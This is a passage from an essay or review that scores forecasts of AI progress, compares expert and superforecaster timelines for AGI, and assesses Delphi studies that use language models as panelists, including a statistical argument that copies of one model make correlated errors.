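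Events overtook some of the long-horizon forecasts within about a year. Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, scores several of them, including his own misses, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
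| AI solves, or greatly helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | Experts 60% likely | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution in September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
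| Share of American work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics. Before AI, mathematicians had solved only one of them. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Its AI agents had found the solution. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. More than 1,000 AI researchers had answered a similar question in December 2024, and their median forecast was about 2054.

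The score on this question also depends heavily on the deadline. The panel's median forecast of a 60 per cent chance by 2040 now has a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But the experts gave only a 20 per cent chance by 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, and that forecast has a much worse score of 0.64. A quarter of the experts were closer than the median, putting the chance by 2040 above 81 per cent.

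The forecast in the last row of the table is less of a failure than it seems. When members answered, the organisers showed them an earlier estimate by economists that 2 per cent of working hours involved AI, so members who answered 4 per cent were predicting that AI use would double. The economists later revised their estimate to a range of 1.6 to 6.6 per cent, with a midpoint of 4.1, for November 2024. If that midpoint is right, AI use rose by about two-fifths, so the panel underestimated the level of use and overestimated its growth.

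### Who came closer

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most. Experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. This matches the tournament results. The heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd thinks anyone who took these leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to eighteen months would have done quite well.

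By 2026, superforecasters' expectations of AI's impact had moved closer to those of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports new answers to a question from the previous summer, which asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies. Answers were on a ten-point scale, with electricity as an example of level 8 and agriculture of level 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, the experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07. The superforecasters still ended slightly below the experts, at 7.89 against 8.06.

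The same survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about software tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. When the survey opened, the best system could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, which implied a doubling time of about seven months. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

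The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, compared with 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The experts' date is hard to reconcile with their answer of 3.4 hours for 2026, because going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only about one and a quarter doublings. If that took until 2030, each doubling would last two to three years instead of seven months. The two medians may come from different people, and an expert could have a good reason to expect a slowdown, but many may simply have found slower progress more natural to expect.

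Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. If a system's score goes from 2 per cent to 4 per cent in six months, someone who expects another two points every six months will forecast 10 per cent after a further eighteen months, whereas someone who expects the score to keep doubling will forecast 32 per cent. Doubling has to stop before 100 per cent, but for a new and difficult test it may be the better guess for several years.

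Feedback between rounds might not have helped much, because nearly everyone erred in the same direction.

Forecasts over a single year have done much better. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. The largest exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

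The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect largely because of its timing. In December 2024, while the survey was under way, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24 per cent, up from a previous best of 2 per cent. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score already exceeded the median that earlier respondents had forecast for a year later. Those who answered after the announcement forecast much higher scores. Gordon and Helmer's worry about news between rounds seems justified, since answering a questionnaire a few days later can change the result more than choosing different respondents.

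Even short-range forecasts can fail quickly. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes predictions a forecaster made in mid-January about AI that year. By early March, the one about the length of software tasks already looked too conservative. The forecaster had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. The forecaster later decided that this prediction had clearly failed too, but on closer inspection found the case ambiguous. Scoring a forecast can therefore depend on how the question was worded as well as on what happened.

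### Dates for human-level AI

These results don't show when AI will match people at everything. Researchers have been predicting dates for this since the 1950s. The best-known recent series of forecasts comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). Each respondent answers once, with no feedback. In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median forecast for when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task was around 2060. In the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047.

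*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares this forecast with the researchers' answers to a related question, about when machines would take over all human jobs. The median answer to that question moved from 2164 to 2116. Some gap between the two forecasts makes sense, because companies may be slow to adopt machines and customers may prefer people. But 69 years is a very long delay, and the wording of the question probably accounts for part of it. Changing the framing while keeping the same definition can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

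The median of 2047 also depends partly on the organisers' method. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, from which the organisers estimated a full curve for that person. They then combined the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgment. The median could be 2047 even if few respondents wrote that year.

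Other groups have also moved their dates closer. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five kinds of forecaster and finds that all had shortened their estimates, though none seemed especially reliable. "AGI", artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of work. A single revision after a surprise like ChatGPT is reasonable, but a long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that forecasters are reacting too little each time. If they expect to shorten their estimates again next year, they should do so now, because a forecast should already include everything they expect to learn.

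The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel tried to make AGI forecasts scoreable by having its members judge whether AGI exists. In spring 2026 they estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that it does. To qualify, a system would have to outperform most professionals at nearly all their non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as they do. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance and expected it in 2050 if it happened. The superforecasters expected it in 2047.

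The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. On the median figures, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. An overall chance of 50 per cent requires a conditional chance of 62.5 per cent, which falls about halfway between the median of 2050 and the upper quartile of 2065. The unconditional median is therefore closer to 2057, though combining medians this way is only approximate.

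Using the panel as judge can make its forecasts harder to interpret. The project had earlier reported a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question was about how panel members would describe progress once 2030 came. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that the answers mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. An expert who expects rapid progress but thinks colleagues will be slow to recognise it should give a low figure. The organisers corrected the wording of their report but maintained that the main findings were unaffected.

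Other forecasters expect much faster progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. This target is narrower than the panel's because it covers only one profession. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, so the definitions explain only part of the difference of more than twenty years between the two forecasts. They also had about six more months of evidence than the panel, including an estimate by METR that progress at Anthropic was twice its historical rate.

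Their recent record is a reason to take them seriously. Several of them wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers considered extreme, and Todd reports that events have since moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described. It underestimated revenue, forecasting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. This record covers less than two years of rising trends. It is weaker evidence for the next step in their argument, in which AI research speeds itself up, because that has only just begun.

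### Capability and its effects

Forecasters who underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve may not have made the same mistake about its effects on society, because hospitals, courts and employers cannot change as quickly as test scores can. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and that none have appeared. AI sales have grown faster than the superforecasters expected but have not yet transformed the economy.

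However, success so far is weak evidence about later years, because "not yet" was an easy forecast to get right over eighteen months. AI that can do most office work might also remove some of the delays itself, by rewriting old software or training staff, and the effects could then arrive much faster than one would expect from past technologies.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's forecasts of social outcomes under two scenarios, slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. Economic growth in rich countries, which has averaged about 2 per cent a year, would reach 5 per cent in 2050 with rapid progress. Average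 life satisfaction around the world would hardly change in either scenario.

If AI progress is rapid, a scorer can ignore the forecasts for slow progress and check only the others. An expert who misjudged the pace of AI could still be right about its effects. For example, many members doubted that new treatments alone would save most of these lives. Their reason, that poverty and weak health systems keep existing treatments from the people who need them, doesn't depend on how good AI gets at mathematics.

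Forecasts of harm would also benefit from separating the chance that a capability arrives from the chance that it then causes harm. Suppose a panel gives a dangerous capability a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, and a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. If the capability is the only route to the catastrophe, the panel should report 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. If the capability then arrives in 2027 and the panel hasn't changed its estimate of the harm, it should raise its forecast to 50 per cent. But if experience shows that defences work nine times out of ten, the right figure is still 10 per cent, even though both original estimates were wrong. Saeri and colleagues collected only the combined probability, so nobody can tell how much their panel's 21.5 per cent forecast for dangerous capabilities should change now that AI has advanced faster than most experts expected.

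## Language models as members of the panel

If human experts tend to misjudge AI in the same way, one option is to try a different kind of panel. Several research teams have run Delphi studies in which language models answer the questionnaires, alongside human experts or in place of them. A panel of language models is cheap and quick to run, and it has no dropouts. The main doubt is whether fifty panelists that all run on one model give independent opinions.

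### A study without human experts

In February 2025, Bertolotti and Mari ran a Delphi study of the future of generative AI with no people on the panel (*An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, 2025). They used one OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, for every role, including the facilitator. The panelists differed only in a short description in their instructions, which gave a nationality, an education, a type and field of experience, and a specialism. A program chose these features at random.

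The researchers wrote the first open questions themselves. The panelists gave short answers, which the facilitator model turned into questions to be answered on a scale from 1 to 5. The model then used the average ratings to write open questions for the next round. To keep the number of questions manageable, a program deleted those that meant nearly the same thing, then removed those most similar to the rest. The panelists learned the group's views only through the new questions and never revised an earlier answer, so the process was looser than a standard Delphi. It stopped after five rounds, whether or not the panelists agreed, because the aim was to generate ideas.

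Bertolotti and Mari ran the study twelve times, with 5 or 15 panelists and 5 or 15 questions. Geopolitical tension came up in all twelve runs, economic inequality in eleven and regulation in ten. The panels expected countries to put self-sufficiency before cooperation, which would split AI into rival blocs with different standards. Poorer countries would rely on open-source AI and could fall further behind if it stayed worse than commercial AI. In one run, the panel predicted "AI refugees", talented people who move to places with better technology and funding. The panels wanted regulation that changes as fast as the technology, but in one run the panel proposed both local rules and a single global framework. The results table marks that run as not covering regulation.

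None of these forecasts has a date or a probability, and many are recommendations, so nobody can score them. The agreement between runs is also weak evidence, since every run used the same model. Inequality between countries or geopolitical tension always came up first, and Bertolotti and Mari could not tell whether this came from their opening questions or from the model.

The answers were mostly positive about AI. The panels often treated too little use of AI as the problem and never raised the possibility that AI could threaten human survival. The constructive tone of the opening questions may partly explain this.

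### Models that support human experts

Other researchers keep the human panel and use language models to support it. Calleo and Pilla's Real-Time AI Delphi (2025), which Sarma and colleagues mention in their review, does this in an online study without fixed rounds. The experts still make the forecasts, so a weak model does less damage than it would as a panelist.

A language model that only supports the panel can still influence the result. Its summary of the experts' comments, like the summaries Saeri and colleagues sent their panel, can leave out an argument that would have changed people's minds. If the model suggests arguments, every expert may read the same suggestion and make the same mistake.

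### Comparisons with human panels

Nóbrega, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Delphi*, had ChatGPT answer questions in the role of well-known people, including the economist Thomas Piketty and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in studies of work and of Brazilian higher education. One of the real people then reviewed the answers ChatGPT gave in his name and agreed with 85 per cent of them. But he was only one person, and it is easier to accept a plausible answer than to come up with the same one independently. Asking him the questions before showing him ChatGPT's answers would have been a better test.

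Lorenz and Fritz (2026) made the most thorough comparison, in *Scalable Delphi*. They repeated three human studies with panels of five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. One panel ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and another on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The panelists gave estimates with reasons, received an anonymous summary from a mediator model, and answered again.

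In the first human study, by Murray and colleagues, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that someone with an AI system's help would succeed in developing malware. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5.0 percentage points on average, and the Claude panel's by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. GPT-5.1 closely matched one human panel, but its estimates must have been at least 11.6 points from the other's on average, and nobody knows which human panel was right.

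The second study, by Barrett and colleagues, covered ten quantities in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand money. The model panels came close to the human medians on probabilities but not on counts, such as the number of attackers. They also gave much lower ransom figures than people did, which Lorenz and Fritz traced to an ambiguous question. According to the briefing, 30 per cent of victims pay a ransom, and those victims pay $550,000. Most of the model panelists multiplied the two and started from $165,000, but the question was about the amount paid by victims who pay. With clearer wording, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6 per cent of the human median at every level of AI ability. The correction was sensible, but rewording only the questions on which models and people disagree will make the two look more alike than they are.

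The models did worst on the longest horizons. In the third study, from 2019, specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, the specialists' median was 120 millimetres, and both model panels gave about 65. For 2300, the two model panels' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

Panels can agree with experts and still be wrong, so Lorenz and Fritz also used questions with known answers. They gave panels the scores of AI systems on cybersecurity tests and asked them to estimate a missing score. The GPT-5.1 and Claude panels missed by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for an estimate that was just the average of the other scores. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and tests, the panels' estimates became little better than guesses. The panels answered only once, so the test did not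 measure whether repeated rounds help. Estimating a missing score is also much easier than forecasting the world in 2040.

### Models against human forecasters

In July 2025, Lu tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions about real events, as edflahavan describes in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*. The leading models matched or beat the average human forecaster but trailed elite ones, and they did notably better on politics than on economics. Much stronger models have come out since, so the gap with elite forecasters has probably narrowed.

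The persuasion tournament showed that the median of many people's forecasts is harder to beat than the average forecaster. A language model could therefore be more accurate than most individuals and still be less accurate than the group's median.

Language models can also forecast as a group. In the AIA Forecaster, which the investment firm Bridgewater's AIA Labs described in November 2025, several copies of a model search for evidence and make forecasts. A supervising copy reconciles their disagreements, and a statistical formula then corrects the probabilities for the model's usual errors. This resembles a Delphi study with a powerful facilitator, though the final answer comes from the supervising copy and the formula rather than from a vote or median.

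### Why a hundred copies are little better than five

Averaging helps because people make different mistakes, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. Copies of one model share the same training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose *n* panelists answer many questions. Each panelist's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two panelists have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors is *n*σ² plus *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ² for the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the panel's average error:

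V = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and a hundred panelists reduce the variance to 0.01σ². If ρ is 0.8, five panelists reduce it to 0.84σ² and a hundred to 0.802σ². Adding more panelists cannot bring it below 0.8σ². The model panel in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) had 50 virtual experts in 40 roles, all running on GPT-4o-mini. If its errors were also correlated at 0.8, its variance would be 0.804σ², and the last 45 experts would have reduced it by only 0.036σ².

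The results of Lorenz and Fritz suggest that 0.8 is a realistic correlation between invented specialists running on the same model. On the ransomware questions, first-round answers differed by 2.4 points on average between different specialists on the same model, and by 4.8 points when the same specialist ran on different models. Variance grows with the square of such differences, so the choice of model contributed about four times as much variance as the choice of specialist. If the two effects simply add up, the correlation is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. After feedback, the differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points, which gives a correlation of about 0.99. These estimates are rough and leave out any mistakes that all the models share.

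Invented backgrounds made little difference to the ransomware answers, and most of that difference disappeared after one round of feedback. These results also cast doubt on two claims about model panels. Bertolotti and Mari consider the bandwagon effect negligible because no panelist has a stronger personality than another. Nóbrega and colleagues argue that invented backgrounds can give a panel diversity even when one model writes all the answers, but telling a model to answer as a glaciologist does not give it any field experience.

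Using several different models helps more than adding copies of one model. If the correlation between models were 0.5, the average of five models' forecasts would have a variance of 0.6σ². With copies correlated at 0.8, the variance would stay above 0.8σ² however many were added. The correlation between different models is unlikely to be close to zero, because AI companies train their models on much of the same text. Human panels have this problem too, as when the experts all underestimated AI progress, but a facilitator can recruit people who have worked in different places and read different things.

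Shared errors also make a model panel's forecasts look too certain. Lorenz and Fritz found that the spread within a panel was a poor measure of uncertainty, and they recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between models instead.

### Old knowledge and leaked answers

A model's training data end at a date called its knowledge cutoff. For GPT-4o-mini this was October 2023, so Bertolotti and Mari's panel forecast AI using information more than a year old. A facilitator can make up for this by adding recent evidence to the briefing. When Lorenz and Fritz gave their GPT-5.1 panel ice-sheet observations made after the original study, its median forecasts fell by 11 to 28 per cent.

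The cutoff also complicates backtests, in which researchers ask a model to "forecast" events that have already happened. The model may have learned the outcomes in training if the events came before the cutoff, or it may find them online if it can search the web. Suppose a model would get a Brier score of 0.20 on questions whose answers it doesn't know, but it has learned the answers to 30 per cent of the questions and gets a perfect score of 0 on those. Its overall score will be 0.7 × 0.20, or 0.14, which makes it look like a much better forecaster than it is.

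Published expert opinions can leak into training data in the same way. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) tests whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro can reproduce the conclusions of six published expert panels. Even a perfect match would be hard to interpret if the model's training data included those publications. Lorenz and Fritz chose two human studies published after their models' training cutoffs, but the ice-sheet study came out years before the cutoffs.

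Newer models have more recent knowledge, but fewer events have happened since their cutoffs, so researchers have less to test them on. The cleanest solution is to record a model's forecasts before the outcomes are known and score them afterwards. Metaculus runs a tournament that compares AI systems with its human forecasters, and its results can provide such evidence for questions that resolve within months. Forecasts about 2040 can't be scored until long after the model that made them is obsolete.

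### Asking AI about AI

Forecasting AI is particularly awkward for a language model. Its training data describe earlier systems and include years of human forecasts that turned out too cautious, so it may also underestimate progress. Its developer also trains it to discuss AI in a certain way, which could be another reason Bertolotti and Mari's panel was so positive.

Human and machine forecasts are also becoming harder to separate. Language models drafted most of the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, while researchers directed, checked and revised the text. If developers train later models on such documents, a panel of models may agree with the published literature partly because earlier models helped write it.

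### The advantages of a cheap panel

A three-round human study usually takes three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. An American assessment of accident risks at five nuclear plants involved several hundred experts and took several years. Few organisations can afford such studies, and AI changes so fast that the answers may be out of date by the time they arrive. Model panels are far cheaper, though Bertolotti and Mari still found the running time substantial. A facilitator can also ask a model panel many more questions without getting shorter answers or losing dissenters to fatigue.

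The most useful advantage is that a facilitator can repeat the whole study. Education came up in six of Bertolotti and Mari's twelve runs, so someone who had run the study once might have reported it as a major theme or missed it. Human studies probably vary in the same way, but researchers seldom repeat one to find out. A facilitator can also remove one piece of evidence from the briefing and see whether the estimates change.

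Repeated runs would have helped Gordon and Helmer, who could not tell how much rewording the question about personality-changing drugs had moved the median date. With a model panel, they could have put each version to the same invented experts, who would have no memory of the earlier versions. People might react to the wording differently from models, so this test would not replace a human study. But it could reveal an ambiguous question, like the one about ransoms, before the facilitator sends it to experts who may answer only once.
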